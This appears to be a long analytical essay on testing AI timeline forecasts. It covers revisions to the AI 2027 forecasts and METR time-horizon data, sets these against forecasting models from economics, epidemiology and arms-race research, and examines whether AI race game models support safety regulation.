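Only 0.6 years of the five-year delay came from measured horizons growing more slowly than expected. Compared with the old model's steady curve, the delay was 3.25 years, which is why it is usually summarized as three to five. The old model's builders had not noticed that it assumed software improvements never get harder to find. It also had a bug in how it filled in the speed-up between the present and the superhuman coder. New data did not expose these mistakes. Six months earlier, a hindcast, meaning a run over past years, had pointed to the part of the program that contained them.

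AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that 2027 had been the forecasters' single most likely year, while their medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance, were later. Newspapers that reported the change as a retreat from 2027 partly confused the two. The table tracks the medians for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

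| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median had been 2070 in 2018 and 2027 in late 2022, so the swings after *AI 2027* were small by his own standards.

The April 2026 revision was mainly a response to new models. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than the 5.5 they had previously assumed. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a constant doubling time of 4 months, that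 change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. He may have been right to lower the requirement, but doing so doesn't measure how fast models are improving. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had adapted the original model and expected later dates, observed that the *AI 2027* team drifted towards those later dates during 2025 and then "snapped back".

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when coding will be fully automated. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months until uplift reaches 20. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028. If uplift were only 1.04, which he treated as roughly the lowest plausible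 value, the growth would take 44 months and full automation would come in spring 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, and medians moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo took the agreement as some reason for confidence. The methods use different data, but the same few people chose the parameters for each, already knowing what they expected. The team admits that it may have been subconsciously biased, and that Lifland saw results from the simpler uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

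Less than three months later the forecasts moved again. METR concluded after an 11-week investigation of Anthropic that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Barring a deliberate slowdown, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers. Their estimates of the chance that the milestone in the table arrives before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent, so the forecasts are back near where Kokotajlo's began.

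The August model did badly on this test. Even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. The forecasters reported the miss within days and listed possible reasons for it, but reached no firm conclusion.

However, the observed speed-up is less certain than the forecast's miss suggests. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the extra speed came from AI. On the central estimate, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 would mean that AI alone raised the rate by a factor of 1.72. That factor would fall to 1.45 if AI's share were one half, or to 1.08 if the share were 80 per cent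 but the total speed-up were only 1.1. The public version of the report omits the evidence for METR's view that growth in training computing power cannot explain the acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated histories that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This step calibrated the model to the November observation, so only later data can test the new date.

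### Keeping score

The team also graded the scenario itself in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), and estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* had predicted that AI would solve 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. It had also predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion.

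The pace figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The 65 per cent figure gives each category of prediction equal weight, while the mean of the individual predictions is 75 per cent and their median is 84 per cent. By August the team put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. But it had dropped some expired predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the apparent improvement may come from excluding earlier misses.

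The choice of curve mattered even more. METR's 80 per cent horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace expected from a central run of the April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the mistaken graph. When METR reported a horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called it strong evidence against the model, but was comparing it with the mistaken graph, where the line reached four hours by the end of the year.

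METR's newest results are harder to score forecasts against. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had anticipated this problem. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) already contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and a test that models nearly always pass can't show how much they have improved.

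The November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI models remain weaker where success takes judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. This weakness matters for any simulation model that uses a coding trend to predict when research will be automated. Horizons for different kinds of work probably differ by several orders of magnitude, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

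Some other forecasts have turned out too slow. The AI Futures Project's history of its own forecasts quotes Lifland writing in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He moved his median for very advanced AI from about 2060 to about 2050. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, with his own settings, gave 2040 for AI that can do almost everything people can. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and according to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. FutureSearch found the *AI 2027* scenario farfetched in 2025, but a year later thought many of its specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality.

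These cases are evidence against assuming that a cautious forecast is a safe one. But they are only examples, and a single surge in capability can make many forecasts too low at once. Some forecasts were also too high. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but it reached 81 per cent. The same respondents underestimated revenue by about half.

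### Date, trend and mechanism

A forecast can get its date right while its trend or its mechanism is wrong. The April 2025 model would be an example if a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Its builders have since made corrections that shift its forecast by about five years, so the original date would have been right only because another error offset the ones they corrected. The date is also not a strong test because it provides a single observation, and people may disagree about whether the event has happened. For example, *AI 2027*'s successor defines full coding automation as the point at which a company would rather lay off its programmers than give up AI for coding. Outsiders can't observe that preference, and the company itself may not know it.

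Trends provide more observations, and forecasters have predicted them fairly well, with horizons growing at roughly the fast rate they assumed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The 2025 figure is close to the 4.5 months in the April 2025 model. This supports the model's doubling time, but its forecast date depended more on the extra 10 per cent.

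To test a mechanism, a forecaster has to find a case where rival mechanisms predict different outcomes. Three explanations for the faster trend since 2024 make different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | Growth slows once this takes up most of the computing power for training |
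| Longer tasks need few additional skills | Time horizons accelerate, but other benchmarks do not |
| AI is speeding up AI research | Most benchmarks accelerate, and continue to do so as AI does more of the work |

In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards the first. He noted that other benchmarks had also sped up, which counts against the second, and thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two. *METR Time Horizons* contains a similar interpretation, in which horizons at 80 per cent success rose quickly while companies expanded reinforcement learning, then returned to their earlier rate of growth.

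The predicted slowdown has not appeared so far in 2026. The team reported continued rapid growth in April, and METR found a further acceleration at Anthropic. This favours the third explanation, and it is better evidence than any fit to earlier years because Kokotajlo had stated his expectation in advance. It is not decisive, because METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, and the slowdown might still come. A stronger test would compare research projects that use different amounts of AI but the same computing power.

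### How to run the test properly

A model's builders should first publish its code, its parameters and a full set of probabilities on a fixed date, and leave that version unchanged while they work on the next. They should also define what they are forecasting and keep to that definition. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made explicit that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is a sensible choice, but some of the team had previously assumed otherwise, and if governments do slow development down, nobody will be able to score the dates.

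Modellers should keep some data out of the fitting. They could, for example, fit the curve to results up to 2023 and forecast 2024 and 2025. Success would prove little, because there are so few points and the modeller already knows the later results, but failure would be informative. Fithian used cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data, fits the rest and scores the predictions for the missing part. This helps to choose between ways of estimating a horizon, but it can't show that the trend will continue, because only future data can test that.

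Every forecast also needs a simple baseline for comparison, usually a straight line through the past trend. A baseline for GPT-5, for example, could start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and was released in February 2025, about five and a half months before GPT-5.

| Forecast for GPT-5 | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| Long-run trend, doubling every 7 months | 26 minutes |
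| AI 2027 model, steady doublings every 4.5 months | 34 minutes |
| AI 2027 model, each doubling 10% shorter | 35 minutes |
| METR's measurement | 25 minutes |

The naive line was much more accurate than the AI 2027 curves. Including the speed-up from AI research, which this comparison omits, would have made the AI 2027 figures slightly worse. The two AI 2027 curves differ by only a minute, so this result can't be used to choose between them. One result is also not enough to reject the faster doubling time. Six months later, horizons on METR's revised set of tasks were slightly ahead of the model's central run.

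Forecasts stated as probabilities need a score that rewards honesty about uncertainty. The Brier score, a common choice, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If AI had sped progress up 1.7 times by November, a forecast of 4 per cent would have scored 0.96², or 0.92, while a forecast of 20 per cent would have scored 0.64 and one of 50 per cent 0.25. A single score means little, because events with a 4 per cent chance do occur, but an average over many questions soon reveals overconfidence.

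Finally, modellers should publish their misses alongside their hits and keep expired predictions in the total. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 of the forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether a 48 per cent hit rate is good depends on how hard the predictions were, which a comparison with a simple baseline forecast would have shown. The most important predictions usually take the longest to grade. For example, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades another well-known set of AI forecasts, marks the intelligence explosion predicted for 2027 to 2029 as pending.

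## How similar models did in other fields

The most important AI forecasts can't be checked for years. Economists, epidemiologists and arms race researchers started modelling earlier, and some of their models can now be checked against data. Six such cases, two of them successes, help show how far a model of AI development could be trusted.

### Austria, person by person

For decades, agent-based models of whole economies could reproduce broad patterns in economic data but were little use for forecasting. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) describe what they believe is the first to compete with standard forecasting methods. Their simulated Austria has 4.7 million economically active people and about 600,000 firms in 62 industries. Firms and households guess future growth and inflation from past values, then trade with one another by simple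 rules.

Official statistics supply most of the parameters. An input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other, gives the amount of steel or electricity a firm needs per unit of output. Tax rates and spending habits come from the national accounts.

To test the model, Poledna and colleagues set it to the state of the economy in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019, ran it 500 times from each starting point and averaged the runs. The table gives the typical error in GDP forecasts, in per cent.

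| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |
| Equilibrium model of the type central banks use | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| One-line rule using only GDP's own last change | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| Statistical model of eight economic series | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| The same, with long-run links between the series | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |

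As Poledna and colleagues claim, the agent-based model did about as well as the type of model central banks use. But it did no better than the one-line rule, and the model in the last row, which contains no people or firms, had smaller errors at every horizon.

Few of these differences are statistically significant, but the test had little chance of detecting a real difference. Three years ahead, the agent-based model's error was about half that of the simpler eight-series model, but even a gap that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50), because ten years contain only three separate three-year periods. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Poledna and colleagues used final, revised statistics and Austria publishes its input-output tables four or five years late. They acknowledge this and leave a real-time test to later work.

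*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extends the approach to 38 countries and reports smaller errors than the original model's. In its example for Austria from 2015 to 2018, every model forecast investment badly.

A good GDP forecast is also little evidence that a model's behavioural rules are right. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) presents a model of Austria with similar tables but quite different firms, which are born, compete and die, and reports that it also forecasts competitively. The paper concludes that the accuracy comes from the tables rather than the behavioural rules. It claims too much for the tables, since the one-line rule forecasts just as well without them. Its conclusion about the behavioural rules is more troubling, because economists now use Poledna's model to explain events as well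 as to forecast them. According to Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, economists applied the model to Canada and attributed inflation after the pandemic first to the cost of inputs, then to expectations and finally to demand from other firms. That explanation depends on the behavioural rules, which the GDP forecasts barely tested.

### Britain in lockdown

Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, describe a model of the British economy that they had used to make a public forecast during the Covid-19 pandemic. They first estimated what each industry would lose directly, based on which jobs people could do from home, which industries counted as essential and how much less customers would buy. The model then followed those losses through the economy day by day. For example, a factory whose supplier has closed runs down its stocks, cuts its output and orders less from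 its other suppliers.

The usual formulas for production fit this situation poorly. Some imply that a steelworks must shut down if its management consultants stop working, while others imply that firms can replace almost any input. Pichler and colleagues instead asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could not do without.

"Production Networks and Epidemic Spreading: How to Restart the UK Economy?", released in May 2020, forecast that UK output in the second quarter would be 21.5 per cent below its level at the end of 2019. The first official estimate, published in August, was 22.1 per cent. The median of other forecasts was about 17 per cent, and the Bank of England's was about 30 per cent.

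This is better evidence than the Austrian comparison because the forecasters made their prediction before anyone knew the result. But they predicted only one number for one quarter, which was already half over. They also did not have to foresee the lockdown, because it was an input to the model.

Nobody has an input-output table for AI research. The nearest equivalent would be a ledger showing how each developer divides its computing power among experiments, training runs and customers, and how much progress each use produces. Whitfill and Wu had to rely on a press report instead. National accounts also help expose mistakes, because every sale is somebody else's purchase, and a model that breaks this rule contains an obvious error. Takeoff models have no comparable check on research effort or progress. Economists can also measure thousands of firms, while takeoff modelers have only a handful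 of AI developers to measure.

### CovidSim

An agent-based model helped persuade the British government to impose its first Covid-19 lockdown. CovidSim, built by Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London, simulates people infecting one another in households, schools and workplaces. On 16 March 2020 the group reported that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour. The government ordered people to stay at home a week later.

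The headline figure could have been roughly estimated without a simulation. The group expected 81 per cent of people to catch the virus and 0.9 per cent of those infected to die, which comes to about 470,000 deaths in a country of 65 million. Nobody can check the forecast against events, because it assumed that the government and the public would not change their behaviour, and they did.

Critics attacked the program, which was long, old and poorly documented. After the group released a tidied version, Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran it and got results close to the published ones. His check showed that the published numbers came from the program, but it did not verify the program or validate the model.

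CovidSim has 940 parameters, but Wouter Edeling and colleagues found in 2021 that its results were highly sensitive to only 19 of them. Three accounted for up to two thirds of the variation: how long an infected person takes to become infectious, how soon infected people isolate, and how well social distancing works. The researchers also found that the simulated deaths matched the recorded ones poorly, even after allowing for uncertainty in the parameters.

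Two of those three parameters concern behaviour. The modellers had good data on where people lived and worked, but none on how Britons would respond to an order that no modern government had given them. Race games also lack data on behaviour, and they don't have good data on the surrounding conditions either.

The missing numbers could not be worked out from the death count either. *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* (Koenen, Balvert and colleagues, 2021) used another epidemic model and found several scenarios that all gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions. The scenarios differed greatly in how many people had already been infected or become immune, which a government needs to know before it relaxes the rules.

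CovidSim's main warning was more reliable than its numbers. The group expected an uncontrolled epidemic to need more than 30 times the available intensive-care beds, so the warning would have held even if that estimate had been ten times too high. Deciding how many weeks to close schools requires more accurate estimates.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the model that most resembles a race between AI developers. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out its two equations, in which x and y are the arms of two rivals:

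dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Each side builds faster when the other has more arms (k and l), builds more slowly when its own arms become a burden (a and b), and has a constant grievance (g and h). The arms race stabilizes if ab is larger than kl and grows without limit if it is smaller.

Richardson compared his equations with the military spending of the two alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support, but that growth doesn't show that the sides were reacting to each other. Suppose that k and l, which measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, are 0.2, and that a and b, which measure how much the burden of its own arms restrains it, are 0.1. If the sides start level and have no grievances, each side's arms grow at a rate of 10 per cent a year. They would grow in exactly the same way if each side ignored the other and its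 own arms manufacturers successfully lobbied for 10 per cent more every year.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about disarmament. Under Richardson's equations, if one side halves its arms, the other stops building, at least for the moment, because 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 is zero. If lobbying drives the growth, the other side keeps building as before. Likewise, rapid growth in several AI companies' computing power cannot show whether the companies are reacting to one another, or whether the rest would slow down if one held back.

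Later researchers looked for direct evidence that rivals react to each other's military spending. *Arms Race Modeling* examines twelve pairs of countries or alliances commonly described as arms races, and finds that the two sides' spending was independent in most of them. Smith concludes that evidence for stable Richardson-type equations is limited. India and Pakistan looked like the best case, with a fairly steady pattern of action and reaction between 1962 and 1997. But the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers, so equations fitted to those 35 years would have given wrong forecasts when forecasts mattered most.

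The tests are hard to interpret, partly because Richardson never specified what x and y measure. A researcher has to choose between spending and warheads, pick an exchange rate and decide how quickly one side can respond. Any of those choices could make the test fail, and a researcher may try many combinations before one succeeds. Even so, Smith points out that Richardson's model has inspired far more empirical work than the game theory of arms races, where researchers tend to illustrate their mathematics with historical examples instead of testing it. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise used the missile race and the space race only as illustrations.

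### Patent races in the laboratory

Economists have also studied races between firms to invent something first. In a well-known theory by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, firms advance in stages, and spending more improves their chance of completing the next one. The theory predicts that the leader will outspend the follower, and that the follower will give up as the gap widens, leaving the leader in effect a monopolist.

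In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) had people play this race. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the end, as predicted, but players in general invested more as they progressed, which the theory did not explain. Zizzo found only limited support for the theory, even under favourable laboratory conditions with known rules and prizes.

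A newer experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, gave some players a head start. Players who were level tried hardest, leaders came next, and followers tried least, which is closer to the theory. The two experiments had different rules, including whether players could benefit from each other's knowledge, so their results may differ only because behaviour depends on such details. A race game about AI has to assume those details too. The newer result also fits poorly with the 2026 AI-race experiment, which suggested that falling behind makes people reckless, though effort and recklessness are different things.

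### The Limits to Growth

World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, links population, industry, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. Industry reinvests its output to grow, until obtaining scarce resources takes the capital it needs to replace worn-out equipment. In the standard run, output and population then collapse. *Computation and the Human Predicament*, in American Scientist, explains that with twice the resources, industry grows larger and its pollution ends the growth a few decades later.

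Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, tested the 1972 scenarios against data from 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. This was an out-of-sample test, but only of the growth that precedes the collapse, because the standard run's turning points come after 2000. Supporters often cite the result as a vindication.

In *Update to Limits to Growth*, Branderhorst (2020) repeated the exercise with newer data and the 2004 version of the model. She counted how often each of four scenarios came closest to the data on ten variables, and counted a tie for every scenario involved.

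| Scenario | What happens in it | Times closest |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse as resources run short | 4 |
| Business as usual with double the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Very rapid technological progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Technology plus a deliberate limit on growth | Welfare stays high | 3 |

Branderhorst takes the overall fit as evidence that the model is accurate. But only one of the two best-fitting scenarios ends in a collapse, and she explains that the data cannot show which is more accurate because the two hardly diverge before 2020. She also compared the scenarios only with one another. A simple continuation of past trends might have fitted just as well, since most of the variables had moved smoothly for decades.

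The fit was also much better for levels than for rates of change. Most levels were within 20 per cent of the data. The death rate, however, was rising in every scenario but not in reality, and the scenarios missed the rate of change in humanity's ecological footprint by 247 to 940 per cent. Rates matter more here, because the main conclusion drawn from the model is that growth will reverse.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used a computer to adjust up to 35 of the model's parameters to fit the data. The overall error fell by 18 per cent compared with business as usual, although the fit to human welfare got worse. One adjusted value puts 102 per cent of the potential workforce in work, which is impossible and suggests that the parameter was compensating for an error elsewhere. In the refitted model, the collapse comes between 2024 and 2030. Nebel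 and colleagues caution against relying on the timing, and say that the model's relationships hold only while growth continues.

Industrial output has kept growing. Gweder and Silungwe (2026), in *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1*, report growth of 0.5 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, with output rising in every region. Berndt Warm, who supports the model, reran the refitted version and got a slump in industrial output by 2025 at the latest. In *A New Calculation of Global Trends* (Warm, 2026), he concedes that the slump "did not occur". He blames data distorted by the pandemic, raises the estimate of initial resources by about a fifth to match car production, and gets a peak around the present. He also shows that car production so far fits three different resource estimates.

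Defenders reply that the pattern of growth and collapse matters more than the date. They can cite *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, 2019), which concludes that the model's sensitivity is high but its trends are stable. But *Validity and Robustness of System Dynamics Global Models* (Duplessix, 2021) cites a 1976 study in which changing certain parameters by 10 per cent changed the outcome qualitatively. Even if the pattern is stable, that only describes how the equations behave. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned of an end to growth before 2100, and the data have neither confirmed nor refuted that warning.

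### Whether six cases can support a lesson

The two economic successes both began from a measured state of the economy, forecast no more than three years ahead and used accounts that have to balance. World3 used rough proxies for several variables and covered two centuries, and Richardson's variables had no fixed meaning. These differences don't prove that good accounts and a short horizon make a model trustworthy, or that takeoff models will fail because they lack both.

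Six hand-picked cases are too few to establish this. If an irrelevant feature is present in two of the six at random, it has a 1 in 15 chance of belonging to exactly the two successes. With ten independent features of this kind, there is about an even chance that at least one separates the successes from the rest perfectly. Both successes also had all three of the real features (the tables, the balanced accounts and the short horizon), so the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

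The choice of cases is another source of bias. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, whose review features Poledna's model prominently, also worked on the lockdown forecast. Modellers also seldom publicise agent-based forecasts that went wrong.

Other cases count against the idea that models do well when they have detailed data. The one-line rule used no input-output tables and still matched Poledna's model, so a forecaster can do without them, at least in a calm decade. The central banks' models had national accounts and still missed the crisis of 2008. CovidSim had detailed data on the population, but its results depended on behaviour that nobody had measured. Zizzo could observe every decision his players made, and the theory still did badly. Good data let researchers find out whether a model worked, but didn't ensure that it would.

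The case for trusting models more over short periods is stronger, because it doesn't rest on these six examples alone. Over longer periods, errors in a growth rate compound and conditions have more time to change, as they did for India and Pakistan. A takeoff model's forecast of next year's computing power therefore deserves more trust than its forecast of what happens after AI takes over research.

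A fairer test of the lesson would start from a list of every model used to publish a dated forecast before a chosen year, including the forgotten ones. Researchers would record each model's data and forecast horizon before looking up the result, then score every forecast against a simple trend.

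## Testing a policy conclusion drawn from a model

A model with a good forecasting record can still lead to bad advice about regulation, because the advice usually concerns a rule that nobody has tried. Past data can show at most what happens without the rule. Any estimate of the rule's effects has to come from the model, so it matters how easily a reasonable change to the model would reverse the advice.

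### When a rule changes behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a model that fits the past can mislead governments, an argument now called the Lucas critique. The relationships in past data reflect how people behaved under the old rules, and people may behave differently under new ones. For example, economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expected the inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappeared.

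Suppose company records show 5 per cent fewer incidents for each extra week of safety testing. A law requiring ten extra weeks would seem to cut incidents by about 40 per cent. But the companies in those records tested for longer because they wanted to find faults. A company that tests only because the law demands it may spend the ten weeks on easy tests, so incidents may fall by less.

Agent-based models, which represent individual decisions instead of statistical averages, avoid this problem only if the rules of behaviour stay the same when the policy changes. In the evolutionary race game, developers imitate whoever earns more, with or without a regulator. A real company facing a large fine might stop imitating its rivals and ask its lawyers to work out the consequences. In the two-developer example, developers that calculated responded to different fines from those that copied.

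To test for this, experimenters could have people play a race game and introduce a fine halfway through. They could then fit the model to the moves made before the fine and use it to predict the moves made afterwards.

### When regulation helps in a short race

The race game that Han and colleagues built leads to unusually definite advice about when to regulate. The version with a short race is simple enough to test by hand, because the final prize outweighs the other payoffs and they can be ignored.

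When both developers are Safe and split the prize, each earns an amount per round that we set to 1. Two Unsafe developers finish s times as fast, so each would earn s per round, but each loses everything with probability p. Each therefore earns (1 − p)s on average. Being Unsafe is better for the developers as a group if (1 − p)s is greater than 1, or equivalently if p is below 1 − 1/s.

Which strategy spreads is a separate question. Suppose half the population is Safe, and add up a developer's payoffs from one race against each type of rival. A Safe developer earns 1 against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe developer wins the whole prize, worth 2s per round, against a Safe rival and gets s against an Unsafe one. Setbacks reduce its total to 3s(1 − p). Unsafe spreads if this total exceeds 1, that is, if p is below 1 − 1/(3s).

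| Setback risk | Better for the developers as a group | Strategy that spreads | Effect of enforcing safety on their average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/s | Unsafe | Unsafe | Lowers it |
| Between the two thresholds | Safe | Unsafe | Raises it |
| Above 1 − 1/(3s) | Safe | Safe | None |

If the setback risk is 50 per cent and s is 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The race is then inside the band where regulation helps, and enforcing safety raises the average payoff from 0.75 to 1. With the same risk but an s of 3, the thresholds are 0.67 and 0.89, so the race is below the band and enforcing safety cuts the average payoff from 1.5 to 1.

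Nobody has measured s or p. Two officials could accept this model, agree on a risk of 50 per cent and still give opposite advice, because one thinks skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the other thinks it makes a developer three times as fast. Han and colleagues say policymakers should find out whether a race is inside the band before regulating it. But it is unclear how they could, because s compares a developer that skips every precaution with one that skips none, and real companies take some precautions and skip others.

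### Changing several numbers at once

A sensitivity analysis that changes one number at a time can miss a reversal in the policy advice. With s = 1.5 and p = 0.5, regulation helps because p is above the threshold of 0.33. Lowering p alone to 0.4 keeps it above the threshold. Raising s alone to 1.8 moves the threshold to 0.44, which is still below 0.5. The advice therefore appears safe, but making both changes together puts p (0.4) below the threshold (0.44), and the advice reverses.

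Varying all the parameters together is better. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran this game with values of s from 1 to 5. If every s in that range and every p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, enforcing safety raises the average payoff in 27 per cent of combinations, lowers it in 60 per cent and makes no difference in 13 per cent. If s can only be between 1 and 2, the figures become 46, 31 and 23 per cent. As with the takeoff models, these percentages depend mostly on the range chosen.

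It is more useful to look for the smallest change that reverses the advice. Starting from s = 1.5 and p = 0.5, raising s to 2 or lowering p to a third is enough. The next step is to check whether any evidence rules out those values, and for this model none does.

### Changing the accounts

Changing the numbers does not test the equations, and in this model one feature of the equations, that payoffs are measured per round, matters more than any of the numbers. In Han and colleagues' model, two Unsafe developers share the same prize as two Safe ones but over fewer rounds, so they earn more per round. Measuring payoffs this way makes sense if a developer can go straight into another race with an equally large prize, but much less sense for a race to AI supremacy, which a developer presumably wins once.

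Suppose we count the prize per race instead. Two Safe developers get half the prize each, and two Unsafe developers each get half the prize multiplied by 1 − p. Safe is then better for the group at any risk above zero, but Unsafe still outcompetes Safe until p reaches two thirds. Regulation therefore helps at any risk between zero and two thirds, whatever the value of s, and the two officials no longer disagree.

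Speed does have some value, because people generally prefer benefits sooner. Suppose a safe race takes five years, s is 3, and a benefit loses 5 per cent of its value for each year of delay. The Unsafe developers get the prize three years and four months earlier, which makes it worth about 18 per cent more. Being Unsafe is then better for the group only if the setback risk is below 15 per cent. With payoffs per round, the threshold was 67 per cent, so most of the range in which regulation appears harmful comes from the choice to count payoffs that way.

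### Adding harm to outsiders

In the basic model, a setback harms only the Unsafe developer. Han and colleagues checked that their short-race thresholds stay the same when competitors share the damage, but this check does not cover harm to the public. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues defend the focus on private risk by arguing that, unlike the risk from climate change, the risk from AI falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone collectively. Even if they are right, the model does not include users, so it leaves out any harm to them.

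To add outsiders to the model, suppose that a race between two Unsafe developers ends in disaster with probability p, and that a disaster does harm to other people worth h times the prize. The payoffs stay per round, an assumption that favours the original result. The lower threshold then becomes (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). The upper threshold doesn't change, because developers who don't bear the harm have no reason to change their behaviour.

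| Harm to outsiders, as a multiple of the prize | Risks at which regulation helps, if s = 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 to 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.33 to 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.06 to 0.89 |

Regulation that looked excessive with s = 3 and a risk of 50 per cent becomes worthwhile once the harm to outsiders exceeds a third of the prize. Harm on that scale is not a far-fetched assumption, since in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who cites this model against regulation has to argue that the harm to outsiders would be small.

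### Networks

Han and colleagues let every developer race against every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead placed about a thousand developers on networks, where each raced against and copied only its neighbours. On a square grid, the results were almost the same. On scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, fewer developers were Unsafe inside the band. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that such networks reduce the need for regulation.

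This is because each developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. In the earlier example with a setback risk of 60 per cent, a Safe developer earned 51 against a Safe rival and 1.8 against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe developer earned 60.5 and 30.6 respectively. With these payoffs, a Safe hub with 40 neighbours, half of them Safe, earns 1,056 in total, and an Unsafe developer with four neighbours, half of them Safe, earns 182. The developer with four neighbours therefore copies the hub, although the hub earns much less per race (26.4 against 45.5).

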